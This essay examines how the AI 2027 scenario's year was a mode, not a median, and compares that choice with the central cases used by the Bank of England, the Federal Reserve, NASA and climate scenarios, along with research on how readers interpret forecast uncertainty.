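Lifland's chance for AGI is probably in the upper part of the range, because he expects a shorter gap between the two milestones when coding automation comes early. His forecast for the superhuman coder is less secure than it looks in the table. This milestone arrives in about March 2027 in the story, and the same calculation gives only a 12% to 26% chance of it happening by then. The Timelines Forecast also assumes no war, pandemic, deliberate slowdown or serious supply chain disruption. Removing those assumptions would lower the early probabilities a little.

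The assumed growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can handle has a larger effect. Lifland was unsure whether this length would keep doubling at a steady pace or whether each doubling would take less time than the last, even before AI began to speed up research. In the original model he gave each possibility 45%, and gave the remaining 10% to a slowdown. After corrections moved the medians of the two model variants to 2029 and 2030, he reported on the forum that the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was still 25% to 40% under these variants. For someone confident that there is no built-in acceleration, he wrote, the chance would be significantly lower but still above 10%. So a person who accepted the rest of the model but rejected built-in acceleration could find 2027 near or below the 15th percentile.

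Alexander's description of AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast" scenario can be confusing because it ranks futures by speed. Ranked by arrival date, the scenario is at about the 20th percentile. Someone who took the 80th percentile to be a date would think the authors expected AGI well before 2027. Both percentiles fall between the 15th and 85th, near opposite ends of that range.

His description on Astral Codex Ten also covered the pace of automation. The rule doesn't, so a scenario can satisfy it for the first milestone and still be much less likely to reach its last milestone on schedule. Suppose an author gives a 20% chance that the superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027 and thinks the story's takeoff speed is the median. If the two are independent, the chance of a coder that early followed by a takeoff at least that fast is 10%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that early arrivals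 always come with fast takeoffs, the chance is 20%. Lifland considers them strongly but not perfectly correlated, so the chance should be between 10% and 20%.

The result also depends on when someone applies the test. In early 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of TED-AI arriving by the end of 2028 at 27%. He considered 2028 the most likely of the three years from 2026 to 2028, so it held at least a third of that chance, leaving at most 18% for arrival by the end of 2027. The chance by the end of 2027 was also at least 10%, because his 10th percentile fell in that year. So 2027, which had passed comfortably at publication, was now close to the 15th percentile limit, and a few months later his forecast moved earlier again. It seems fairest to judge the authors by what they believed when they published, but a reader choosing which scenario to prepare for has more reason to use the current forecast.

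### Believing the timeline one prefers

Ord worries that government ministers who hear how uncertain AI timelines are will feel free to believe whichever one they like, as long as experts consider it credible. He compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because experts also find that quite credible.

The mayor has chosen the most likely outcome and is still being irresponsible, because a 20% chance is enough to justify any preparations that would prevent more than five times their cost in damage. Choosing the most likely outcome, or one inside some credible range, doesn't excuse ignoring the others. Ord makes the same point about Kokotajlo's distribution over presidential terms. He thinks planning only for the most likely term would clearly be a mistake, because people would fail to hedge against an earlier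 arrival and miss the opportunities of a later one.

This is a serious objection to the looser claim if a "defensible" year is one that people may plan around. A minister who dislikes regulation could choose a story set in 2038, an activist who wants a moratorium could choose one set in 2027, and both could truthfully say that their year was inside the range. The minister might also treat the disagreement as a reason to wait, but Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when it will be too late for most useful responses.

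The natural reply is that a writer can describe a scenario without betting on it. The mayor's mistake was to leave the town unprepared. A writer who describes an eruption hasn't made that mistake, and might help the mayor see what an evacuation would require. Ord calls AI 2027 an important illustrative scenario and blames many media outlets for reporting it as a sharp prediction. He also recommends that governments do more to hedge against an early arrival, which a story set in an early year could encourage.

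Someone can write a story in which AGI arrives in 2027 and still bet against AGI by 2027 without contradicting themselves. In 2026, Alexander gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defining it as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought such AI would make employment in those jobs collapse by the end of 2027, and offered him a bet at three to one. Those odds would be fair for an event with a 25% chance, though other commenters pointed out that employment might fall later, because companies would take time to adopt such a system. At even odds, someone with Alexander's forecast should bet *against* AGI by 2027.

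The reply works only as long as the writer and readers treat the story as one possibility and don't act as if the other dates were ruled out. Ord thinks this may already be happening among people who work on the risks of AI. He believes they hedge strongly against an early arrival and that some may be betting on it instead of just hedging, although he admits it's hard to know what everyone is working on.

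The co-author's rule also has a practical advantage over the looser claim, because it makes it much harder to choose a year for convenience. In the lognormal example, the looser claim allows any year from 2027 to 2038, so a writer can start with the policy they want and look for a year that suits it. The mode may not be the best year for a story, but requiring it leaves only 2028, or at most 2028 and its two neighbours, which are almost as likely.

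## How other fields choose a central case

Central banks, cost estimators and climate researchers have been choosing one case from a wide range of possible futures for longer than AI forecasters have, and they don't agree on which case to choose. The Bank of England published a mode for nearly thirty years. The US Federal Reserve publishes a median of modes, and NASA usually commits to a cost and date that it thinks it has a 70% chance of meeting. Many climate researchers used a scenario near the top of the range as if it were the expected one.

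### The Bank of England's fan chart

From 1993 to early 1996, the Bank of England published its inflation forecast as a single line with a shaded band around it. The band extended above and below the line by the average error of past forecasts, so inflation should have stayed inside it a little more than half the time. According to *The Inflation Report projections* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, 1998), the Bank dropped this chart because readers concentrated on the line, which looked more precise than it was, and often mistook the edges of the band for upper and lower limits.

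The replacement, the *fan chart*, shows a probability distribution for inflation in each future quarter. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, built the distribution with its staff in three steps:

1. They chose a consistent set of most likely assumptions about the economy and used a model to turn them into a path for inflation. This path was the central projection, which the Bank defined as the mode.
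2. They set the width of the distribution, starting from the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years and adjusting it if the future looked more or less uncertain than the past.
3. They looked for lopsided risks. For each one, they ran the model with a plausible alternative assumption, multiplied the effect on inflation by a probability, and added up the results.

The total from the third step gave the gap between the mean and the mode, because weighting alternatives by their probability produces a mean. The Bank used this gap to measure what it called the balance of risks. In 1997, for example, several building societies became banks and gave their members windfall payments. The Bank assumed that people would spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but it thought spending was much more likely to be above that amount than below it.

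The curve itself was a *two-piece normal distribution*, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another at the peak. If the two halves have standard deviations σ₁ (below the mode) and σ₂ (above it), then:

- chance of an outcome below the mode = σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂)
- mean − mode = √(2/π)·(σ₂ − σ₁)

Suppose the mode is 2.5%, σ₁ is 1 percentage point and σ₂ is 1.5. Inflation has a 60% chance of exceeding the central projection. The median is about 2.8% and the mean about 2.9%. If the inflation target is also 2.5%, the central projection is on target even though the forecasters think inflation will probably be above the target.

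The shading also started from the mode. Staff widened a band around it, keeping the probability density equal at both edges, until the band held 10% of the probability, and colored it the darkest red. Each lighter pair of bands added another 10%, until the bands together held 90%. In the example, the darkest band runs from about 2.4% to 2.7%, so it contains neither the median nor the mean. Britton and colleagues acknowledged that this could happen when the risks were heavily unbalanced.

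Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, soon raised the same objection to the Bank's choice of the mode that critics later made to AI 2027's date. He argued that the mode implied an unrealistic all-or-nothing penalty for errors, and that it underestimated average inflation over several years, which was how the Bank's goal of monetary stability was defined. He proposed basing the chart on central intervals, which leave equal probability on either side, and thought this gave a better picture of the risk of inflation above the target.

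The Bank had a good practical reason to start from the mode. A consistent set of assumptions gave the committee a baseline, even though any single projection had little chance of being exactly right. The committee could later compare the economy with that baseline and see which assumptions had failed. A scenario writer needs assumptions that fit together for much the same reason.

### What the Bank changed

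Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting methods after it and other central banks missed the surge in inflation that began in 2021. By then the Bank was publishing modal and mean forecasts side by side. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) found that the committee's adjustments to the width and skew of the fan charts had little or no explicit basis in data and so gave a false sense of precision. The public paid little attention to the charts, and journalists rarely showed them.

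He recommended that the Bank drop the fan charts and the mean forecasts, which depended on the charts. In their place, he wanted it to publish its record of forecast errors, describe the main risks in words, and add a few alternative scenarios chosen for their relevance to the current decision.

Bernanke also noticed that the Bank was mixing statistics. Its forecast was supposed to show the most likely outcome, or mode, but it used the market's path for interest rates, which is a mean, leaving aside risk premiums. AI 2027 contains a similar mixture, since its date was a mode and its pace after that was closer to a median.

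Another of Bernanke's criticisms is relevant to the idea that AI 2027 was only a conditional forecast. The Bank's central projection assumed that interest rates would follow the market's path and that the government would carry out its announced policies, even when committee members expected something else. In November 2022 the Bank forecast a long recession, largely because the market path put interest rates higher than the committee probably expected. The recession didn't happen. The Bank had stated its assumptions clearly, but Bernanke thought that its reputation suffers when such a forecast proves wrong, whatever conditions it attached. This was his judgement, and he didn't measure the damage, but it suggests that having stated the conditions is a weak defence once newspapers have reported a forecast.

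The Bank of England used to call its central projection the committee's "best collective judgement", a phrase that Bernanke criticised as undefined. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, agreed and called it "ambiguous, open for discussion and negotiation", according to MNI's *Perceptions Gap Between BOE Projections And MPC*. The Bank now describes the projection as a reasonable baseline that a majority of the committee accepts. Bank staff acknowledge in the *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) that the projection may not always match the outcome that the committee considers most likely.

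The Bank of England has kept its fan charts for now. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) explains that their width comes from past forecast errors, and that the committee describes the balance of risks in words instead of reshaping the fan. Readers therefore have to look in the text to learn which way the committee thinks the projection is more likely to be wrong.

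The new label is more accurate than the old one but less informative, because a "reasonable baseline" could be a mode, a median or neither.

In April 2026, after a conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices, the Bank published three scenarios, labelled A, B and C, and no central forecast. In the speech *Central reservations*, committee member Taylor (2026) repeated a warning from the economist Charles Goodhart that people tend to assume the middle one of three scenarios is the central one. Taylor added the forecast that the Bank's usual method would have produced, and it fell between A, the mildest scenario, and B, so that assumption would have been wrong in this case.

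Taylor argued that the central forecast exists whether or not the Bank publishes it, because staff can't build an alternative without knowing what it is an alternative to. He also worried that if the Bank gave no central view, markets and commentators would supply their own. The central projection was back by July, when the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) presented it alongside a milder and an adverse scenario. The committee said inflation was more at risk of being above the projection than below it.

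### The Federal Reserve's median of modes

Every quarter, each policymaker at the US Federal Reserve submits the rates of growth, unemployment and inflation they think most likely over the next few years, assuming interest rates follow the path they consider appropriate. The Fed publishes the submissions without names and reports the median for each variable and year.

This median measures something different from the medians in AI forecasts. It is the middle answer when the policymakers' answers are put in order, so it describes how their views differ rather than how uncertain any of them is. The following table gives an example with three imaginary policymakers who all think unemployment could rise much more easily than fall.

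| Policymaker | Most likely unemployment rate | Rate with even odds of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| B | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| C | 4.5% | 5.0% |

The published median would be 4.2%, which is B's mode. But all three policymakers, including A, the most optimistic, think unemployment will probably be higher than that. So 4.2% isn't anyone's median forecast or the median of their pooled beliefs.

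Medians taken separately for each variable can look like a coherent forecast even if no policymaker believes in it. For example, if three policymakers forecast growth of 1%, 2% and 3%, and inflation of 3%, 1% and 2% in the same order, the medians are 2% growth and 2% inflation, a combination that none of the three forecast.

Bernanke instead mentions that the public sometimes mistakes the projections for the official view of the Fed's policy committee. The interest-rate projections, known as the dot plot, are especially easy to misread because they show what each policymaker thinks the committee should do, which may differ from what they expect it to do. The Fed also asks policymakers whether the risks to each variable lie mostly above or below their projection. The answers give readers some idea of the skew, but they don't turn the published figure into an even-odds forecast.

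The AI 2027 team could have produced the same kind of number. All five authors had modes at or near 2027, so the median of their modes would have been about 2027. Publishing this as "the team's median" would have been accurate in the Fed's sense but badly misleading to anyone who thought it meant even odds.

### Budgets for large projects

Cost estimators have a rule against adding up modes. In its *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide*, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, warns that the sum of the most likely costs of a project's parts usually has less than a 50% chance of covering the total cost. The same problem makes a story built from its most likely steps end too early. The office recommends that estimators instead simulate the whole project and report how likely it is to stay within a given budget.

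NASA also includes the schedule. For its larger projects, it calculates a *joint confidence level*, the chance that a project will both stay within a given cost and finish by a given date. It normally commits to a cost and date at the 70% level and expects to fund the project at no less than the 50% level. This standard is demanding because the project must meet both targets. If a project has an 80% chance of meeting its budget and an 80% chance of meeting its deadline, it has only a 64% chance of doing both if the two are independent. In practice they are correlated, because delays usually cost money.

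In September 2015, NASA committed to having Orion, its capsule for carrying astronauts beyond Earth orbit, ready for its first flight with a crew by April 2023, at a cost of $6.77 billion from that October until the flight. These figures were at the 70% confidence level. The engineers kept working towards August 2021, which NASA considered possible but less certain. Some news reports described the announcement as a delay of nearly two years, even though NASA had not given up the earlier date. The newspapers that compared AI 2027's modal year with its authors' later medians made a similar mistake.

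Orion had not carried a crew by April 2023 either. One miss doesn't discredit a commitment made at 70% confidence, since three in ten such commitments should fail. But the method can only account for the risks that estimators include, so the stated confidence level can still be too high.

NASA's two dates served different purposes. A team may work faster towards a date that is hard to meet, while Congress needs one that NASA will probably meet. AI 2027 had only one date, which some readers treated as a warning and others as a commitment.

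### The climate scenario called "business as usual"

Climate models need assumptions about future emissions. In 2011, researchers published four standard pathways, each named for the extra heating it would cause by 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, reaches 8.5 watts per square metre. It came from near the top of the range of scenarios with no climate policy. But many papers and news stories called it "business as usual", which sounds like a prediction of what will happen if nobody does anything new.

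Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in a 2020 comment in *Nature*, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, that researchers should stop presenting RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome. RCP8.5 leads to almost 5°C of warming by the end of the century, whereas they thought existing policies pointed to about 3°C. It would also require roughly a fivefold increase in coal use. They worried that exaggerating the danger would make cutting emissions seem harder than it is and encourage defeatism. They still wanted researchers to study extreme cases, which can reveal serious risks, and they wanted scenario developers to say how likely each pathway was.

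Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied the same year with *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total CO2 emissions since 2005 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5, and argued that the scenario also best matched the emissions expected up to mid-century under current and stated policies. They thought it remained useful for assessing risks over the next few decades. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on emissions from land-use change, and that RCP8.5's fossil fuel emissions were already diverging from realistic projections.

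Both sides had a point, partly because they were looking at different periods. The pathways had not diverged much by 2020, so agreement up to then was weak evidence about 2100, when RCP8.5 depends on a huge expansion in coal use. AI 2027 has the same problem on a shorter timescale. Progress at 70% to 90% of its pace in the first year or so is some evidence for the early part of the scenario, but much weaker evidence for the takeoff, which departs furthest from current trends.

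The scenario designers for the current round of climate models, led by Detlef van Vuuren, have since lowered the top of the emissions range. Their seven pathways have plain names such as "high", "medium" and "very low". The high pathway has lower emissions than SSP5-8.5, which succeeded RCP8.5 in the previous round. The designers now consider SSP5-8.5 implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. The medium pathway assumes that current policies continue, so it is closer to what most people mean by "business as usual".

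RCP8.5 had a good use as a high scenario, and most of the trouble came from the label "business as usual", which made it look like the expected outcome. A writer who sets a story in an early year as a warning runs the same risk, especially if the year is in the title and the explanation is elsewhere.

### What carries over to a single event

The Bank of England's long use of the mode isn't a very good precedent for setting a scenario in the modal year, because the Bank forecasts an unknown value at a known date, while an AI forecaster has a known event with an unknown date. The Bank's central projection showed the most likely state of the economy in each quarter. A projection of an AI milestone made the same way would show, for each date, whether the milestone is more likely to have arrived or not. Seen from today, arrival becomes the more likely state at the median date. In the lognormal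 example, AGI would therefore appear in the central projection in January 2031, the median, and not in 2028, the most likely year.

NASA's 70% level carries over better, but in the opposite direction. Like the planning dates for AGI, it depends on how much more harm an error does in one direction than in the other, and that reasoning works for a single project. The 70th percentile is the best choice if each dollar of shortfall does about 2.3 times as much harm as a dollar set aside unnecessarily. Being careful means choosing a high budget or a late deadline, but an early date when preparing for AGI. The same ratio would then give the 30th percentile, which is December 2028 in the lognormal example.

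Wallis's argument for the mean depends more on repetition. Inflation above the forecast in one year adds to inflation above it in the next, so someone aiming for an average over many years has good reason to care about the mean. That reason doesn't apply to AGI, which will arrive at most once.

Repeated forecasting matters most for checking whether the stated uncertainty is right. The Bank could base the width of its fan on ten years of its own errors. Staff can also test whether its forecasts are biased, as they did in the Forecast Evaluation Report, which found that the Bank had overpredicted unemployment since 2015. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found that the Bank's fans for inflation were relatively well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell in each band about as often as they should. Its fans for economic growth were less well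 calibrated.

Even with a forecast every quarter, this kind of evidence accumulates slowly. The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* could compare only 22 of the two-year-ahead inflation charts with what had happened. These charts dated from February 1998 to May 2003. Because each looked two years ahead, many covered mostly the same events, and together they spanned fewer than four separate two-year periods.

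Forecasters of AGI have no past arrivals to learn from. Kokotajlo and Lifland can check their predictions about test scores, revenue and computing power, and a bad record on those would be a reason to widen their distributions. A good record would be less conclusive, because someone can predict the next year of AI progress well and still be wrong by a decade about when it will lead to AGI. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that alone won't show whether the nearly 50% chance Kokotajlo gave the superhuman coder was reasonable, just as Orion's missed date didn't show whether 70% was reasonable.

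## What transparency requires

The 15-to-85 rule lets authors set a story in their modal year if they are transparent about it, but the co-author who proposed the rule didn't explain what transparency requires. AI 2027 disclosed that 2027 was a mode. Nine months later, several newspapers compared it with medians anyway, which suggests that a true, public disclosure can fail to reach most of the people who need it.

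### Where the authors put it

On the day of publication, a reader could have learned what "2027" meant in three places, one of which was the footnotes. Harms, whose essay appeared the same month, wished the authors had warned more visibly that the story would probably look too fast in hindsight. He found the warning in a few inconspicuous places, such as the first footnote.

Another disclosure was the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, where Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no". He gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and put the other members' medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. This was the clearest of the three disclosures, but it appeared on Alexander's blog, so people who came to the scenario from a news story or a friend's link would probably have missed it.

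The Timelines Forecast gave medians and 80% intervals from Lifland, Jurkovic and the FutureSearch forecasters for the arrival of the superhuman coder. It gave none from Kokotajlo, although the story's date was supposed to represent his view, so readers could not use it to check whether 2027 was his mode.

The main text of *AI 2027* has plenty of general statements of uncertainty. In the opening pages, the authors describe the story as one of many possible futures and call their task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. Just before the story reaches 2027, a box explains that the forecast up to the end of 2026 is much better grounded than the rest. These statements warn readers that the events are guesses, but they don't give a probability for the date. The comparison with a world war even assumes the date and expresses doubt only about what would happen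 then.

The AI Futures Project runs a role-playing exercise that begins in April 2027 of the scenario, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder. The project's *About Us* page says the exercise starts there because it is the last period that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". The reasons given are about governments and computer security, so the team probably meant that the situation was robust, not the month. But a reader could reasonably conclude that the team was fairly sure of a superhuman coder by April 2027, although even Kokotajlo put the chance of one by December 2027 below 50%.

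The two endings had a similar limitation. Lifland told AXRP that the team included a second one partly because a single ending might make them look more confident than they were. But both endings branch from the same 2027, so they convey the team's uncertainty about how the story would end but not about when it would happen.

On 22 November 2025, *AI 2027* added a short bracketed paragraph to its front page "to prevent misunderstandings". In it, the authors write that they don't know exactly when AGI will be built, that 2027 was their modal year at the time of publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". It is the seventh paragraph on the page, two below the one that gives predictive accuracy as their goal.

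The addition was an improvement because it put the word "modal" on the page that everyone sees, but it still contains no median. "Somewhat longer" has to cover both Kokotajlo's 2028 and Lifland's 2031, and the phrase links to a statistics website's tutorial about right-skewed histograms. The sentence also has a footnote, the third on the page. In *The AI 2027 Report* (2025), a blog's copy of the opening text from that May, the third footnote follows a paragraph about predictions by AI companies' chief executives. An existing note therefore seems to have been moved so that readers would connect it with the date.

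The paragraph also came nearly eight months after publication, long after the scenario's first rush of readers.

### The year in the title

Far more people saw the title than read any footnote. Kokotajlo recalled that his colleagues persuaded him the title should be short and include "27". He used another candidate, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", as an unofficial subtitle when he posted the scenario on a forum.

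One critic, whom the team had interviewed early in the project, later wrote that the title gave up credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain, at the expense of people who had been more careful. He hadn't complained at the time because he didn't expect a complaint to have any effect. Kokotajlo was fairly confident that it would have, writing that the team wasn't attached to the title and would probably have chosen a different one. The critic accepted that staying quiet might have been a mistake.

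Others defended the title. One participant thought "AI 2027" summarised the scenario neatly and that no alternative would have attracted as much attention. Another preferred it to "What Superintelligence Looks Like" because it made a smaller claim, which he paraphrased as the belief that something big would happen with AI in 2027, together with a scenario about it. Even someone who liked the title and knew the project well therefore took it to express a belief about what would happen in that year, rather than to give the most likely year among many. A member of the team insisted in the same discussion that AI 2027 was obviously not a confident prediction and that the website made this clear. It is clear to people who read the website closely, but most people who have heard of AI 2027 know only the name.

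According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the year in the team's next title, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is the date to which the AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence, not a mode or a median. While the team was still writing the new scenario, Lifland told AXRP that its default date for AGI would probably be roughly 2030. A reader who took "AI 2027" as a forecast could wrongly conclude from "AI 2040" that the team had moved its forecast thirteen years later.

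Either removing the year or adding a few words would have avoided this. Alexander's subtitle for the launch post, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", was short enough to go under the scenario's own title. Every visitor would then have seen that the date was uncertain, though not how much later some of the authors' medians were.

### How newspapers read it

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a list of mistakes it had found in coverage of its new model. It accused the Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror of implying that the authors had been confident about 2027. It also complained that coverage had compared the old mode with the new model's output and confused Lifland's inputs with Kokotajlo's view. The articles mostly support these complaints, although some of the mistakes are much more serious than others.

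The worst example is Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which opens by claiming that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, that is roughly when the superhuman coder arrives, so the article put the deaths about three years earlier than the scenario does. It also left out the other ending and the uncertainty. It then reported that Kokotajlo now forecasts superintelligence in 2034. That appears to be the figure the project's website was showing with Lifland's inputs, so Inc. probably belonged on the list for that mistake too.

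The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* is more instructive because its reporter had most of the right information. The article describes 2027 as the "most likely year" for AI to automate coding, and it quotes Kokotajlo explaining that his team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication. Yet it then reports a delay of about three years, with automated coding moving from 2027 to the 2030s and superintelligence due in 2034. The project was right to list the Independent for its comparison of dates, but not for implying that the authors had been confident.

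The Independent also ran a bullet-point version, and each round of shortening made the old forecast look firmer. The first bullet is that AI 2027 "initially predicted" that superintelligence could arrive by 2027. The bullet about Kokotajlo keeps his remark that progress has been slower than expected but omits the part about longer timelines at publication.

The complaint against the Guardian seems a little harsh, because its article probably also ran in the Irish Examiner, and that version included the "most likely" caveat. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) wasn't on the project's list, but its subheading described a "doomsayer" rethinking the date of humanity's end.

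A team member wrote in a discussion of the post that they had contacted all of the publications. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong.

The authors accepted part of the blame. They called the comparison of a mode with a median wrong "but tricky", because they hadn't reported their new mode or their old medians very prominently. Judging by the Independent's article, this was the main problem. Its reporter knew that the old timelines had been longer than 2027 but not by how much, and the only old date close at hand was the one in the title. Journalists also attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo, probably because Kokotajlo is better known. Lifland pointed out on AXRP that the website named him right next to the graphs.

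### How much the comparison exaggerated

The same revisions can look large or small depending on which dates one compares. The table uses the AGI forecasts from April 2025 and January 2026. Forecasts that give only a year are counted as mid-year, as in the AI Futures Project's own records. The new modes are those Lifland gave on AXRP.

| Comparison | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Old mode with new median | 2027 to December 2030, about 3.5 years | 2027 to January 2035, about 7.5 years |
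| Old median with new median | 2028 to December 2030, about 2.5 years | 2031 to January 2035, about 3.5 years |
| Old mode with new mode | 2027 to 2028 or 2029, 1 to 2 years | about 2027 to 2028 or 2029, 1 to 2 years |

A reader who counts from the start of 2027 would think Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by almost four years, but his median moved by about two and a half. The exaggeration is worse for Lifland, because his distribution was wider and his mode and median were further apart to begin with.

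The forecasts had moved later, and the authors couldn't fairly have used the small change in their modes to play this down. When a distribution gets wider, its mode can stay almost still while its median moves by years. The probability of arrival by a fixed date is often easier to interpret than either. Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 was between 25% and 50% at publication, and Lifland thought it was still about 20% after the revision. The headline "AI expert now thinks AGI by 2027 is less likely" would have been accurate, though not very eye-catching.

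### What experiments show about readers

In April 2025, Harms expected people to look back on the scenario and decide that it had been too fast, largely because most people aren't used to reading forecasts. He didn't know how to avoid this. Ord later claimed more specifically that most people treat a named year as the moment they may start complaining. In *Broad Timelines* he added that when such a year passes uneventfully, people may dismiss the wider community along with the person who named it.

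The newspapers were faster than either man expected. They reported a missed prediction when the predicted year was still twelve months away.

I know of no experiment that has tested Ord's claim directly, by asking people what they take a forecast year to mean. But psychologists have studied how trust changes when a forecast gives a single value and turns out wrong. In 2012 Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published three experiments in which participants played the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty for ice. Participants who also saw a measure of the uncertainty made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who had seen only a single temperature became reluctant to act on them, and the uncertainty information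 reduced this effect.

This supports Ord's worry about single numbers, but it gives some reason to doubt Harms's view that nothing can be done. A 2015 follow-up by LeClerc and Joslyn is more relevant to the argument about AI 2027. It used the same kind of task but varied how often the advice to salt the roads was a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. Making false alarms slightly less common had no significant effect on whether people followed the advice, but adding a probability to the forecast did help. If the same is true of scenarios, printing the chance of arrival by 2027 would have protected the authors' credibility more than moving the story to 2028.

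That condition is doubtful. The participants made many decisions and saw the result of each one, so they could learn how much to rely on a probability. Nobody will get that kind of repeated feedback on forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

Calling a year "most likely" creates a different difficulty. In 1998, Paul Windschitl and Gary Wells described the alternative-outcomes effect, in which people judge an outcome's chances by comparing it with its strongest competitor. Suppose someone holds 21 of the 88 tickets in a raffle, a 24% chance of winning. People feel that this person has a better chance if the other five players hold 14, 13, 15, 12 and 13 tickets than if one rival holds 52 and the rest only a few, although the probability is the same in both cases.

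A modal year is like the 21 tickets in the first raffle, because it has many rivals, each less likely than it is. Telling readers that 2027 is the most likely year could therefore make them too confident in it, even if they understand the words. Printing the probability next to the phrase fixes this.

The phrase can also be ambiguous. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". He may have meant that no other two-year period was as likely, or that it would probably happen by the end of 2027, which are very different forecasts.

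A reader commenting on the project's January post suggested borrowing from intelligence analysts, who have tried to tie words such as "probable" to fixed ranges of probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar. David Budescu and colleagues tested its system in 2009 and found that people interpreted the panel's phrases as much less extreme than the official definitions, even when they could consult those definitions. Putting the numbers in the same sentence as the words worked better.

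Authors might fear that admitting so much uncertainty would reduce readers' trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants, published in 2020, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a topic such as unemployment, migration or global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty in both formats, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

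In 2018, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found something similar for predictions. Across eleven studies with 4,806 participants, people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a probability. When they had to choose between an adviser who gave certain advice and one who gave uncertain advice, they more often chose the uncertain one.

Neither result transfers perfectly. Van der Bles and colleagues studied facts about the present, where the ranges were fairly narrow, and a range from 2027 to after 2050 might strike people as useless. Still, both results favor numbers over words, and AI 2027's front page mostly used words. The November 2025 paragraph opens with an admission of ignorance followed by "somewhat longer", the format that did worst in both sets of experiments. The results also count against Ord's suggestion that "no idea when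 it will happen" summarizes a wide forecast well. It may be a fair description, but an adviser who uses it will probably lose more trust than one who gives the interval.

### What an uneventful 2027 would show

At the end of 2027, many people will want to know whether AI 2027 was wrong. Suppose one forecaster gave a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by then, a rival gave it 5%, and it hasn't arrived. The first forecaster gave this result a 60% chance, and the rival gave it 95%. The odds in favor of the first forecaster should therefore be multiplied by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, which is called the *likelihood ratio*.

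A reader who initially trusted the two forecasters equally had odds of 1 to 1. The odds are now 0.63 to 1, so the reader should put 39% of their trust in the first forecaster and 61% in the rival. This is only weak evidence against the first forecaster. The next table repeats the calculation for other forecasts against the same rival.

| Chance of arrival by the end of 2027 | Chance of no arrival | Likelihood ratio if it doesn't arrive | Trust afterwards, starting from 50% |
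|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.53 | 34% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.63 | 39% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.84 | 46% |

Kokotajlo's forecast for the superhuman coder belongs near the second row, and the lowest of his co-authors' figures belong in the fourth. Someone who knows only the title might put them all in the first row and dismiss them completely. Most of the credibility the authors could lose in 2028 therefore depends on what people think they predicted, which they can still influence.

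If the milestone does arrive by the end of 2027, the likelihood ratio for the 40% forecast is 0.40/0.05, or 8, and trust in the first forecaster should rise from 50% to 89%. A fair reader should therefore change their trust much more after a success than after a failure, because the rival gave success only a 5% chance.

A wide distribution limits how much trust a forecaster loses after one uneventful year, but the losses would add up over ten. If the first forecaster gave the milestone an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2032 and the rival gave it 15%, and it still hadn't arrived by then, the ratio would be 0.20/0.85, or 0.24, and trust in the first forecaster would fall to 19%.

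"Uneventful" can also mean very different things. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. They calculated that at 65% the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. In that case, the milestone might not have been reached by the end of 2027 but might look very close.

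Suppose the first forecaster had divided the 60% into 55% for "not yet, but close" and 5% for "progress has stalled", and the rival had divided the 95% into 45% and 50%. If AI is close to the milestone at the end of 2027, the likelihood ratio is 55/45, or about 1.2, so the evidence slightly favors the first forecaster even though the milestone hasn't arrived. If progress has stalled, the ratio is 5/50, or 0.1, which comes close to refuting the first forecaster's view. Readers in 2028 will learn more from how far AI has come than from whether one milestone has arrived.

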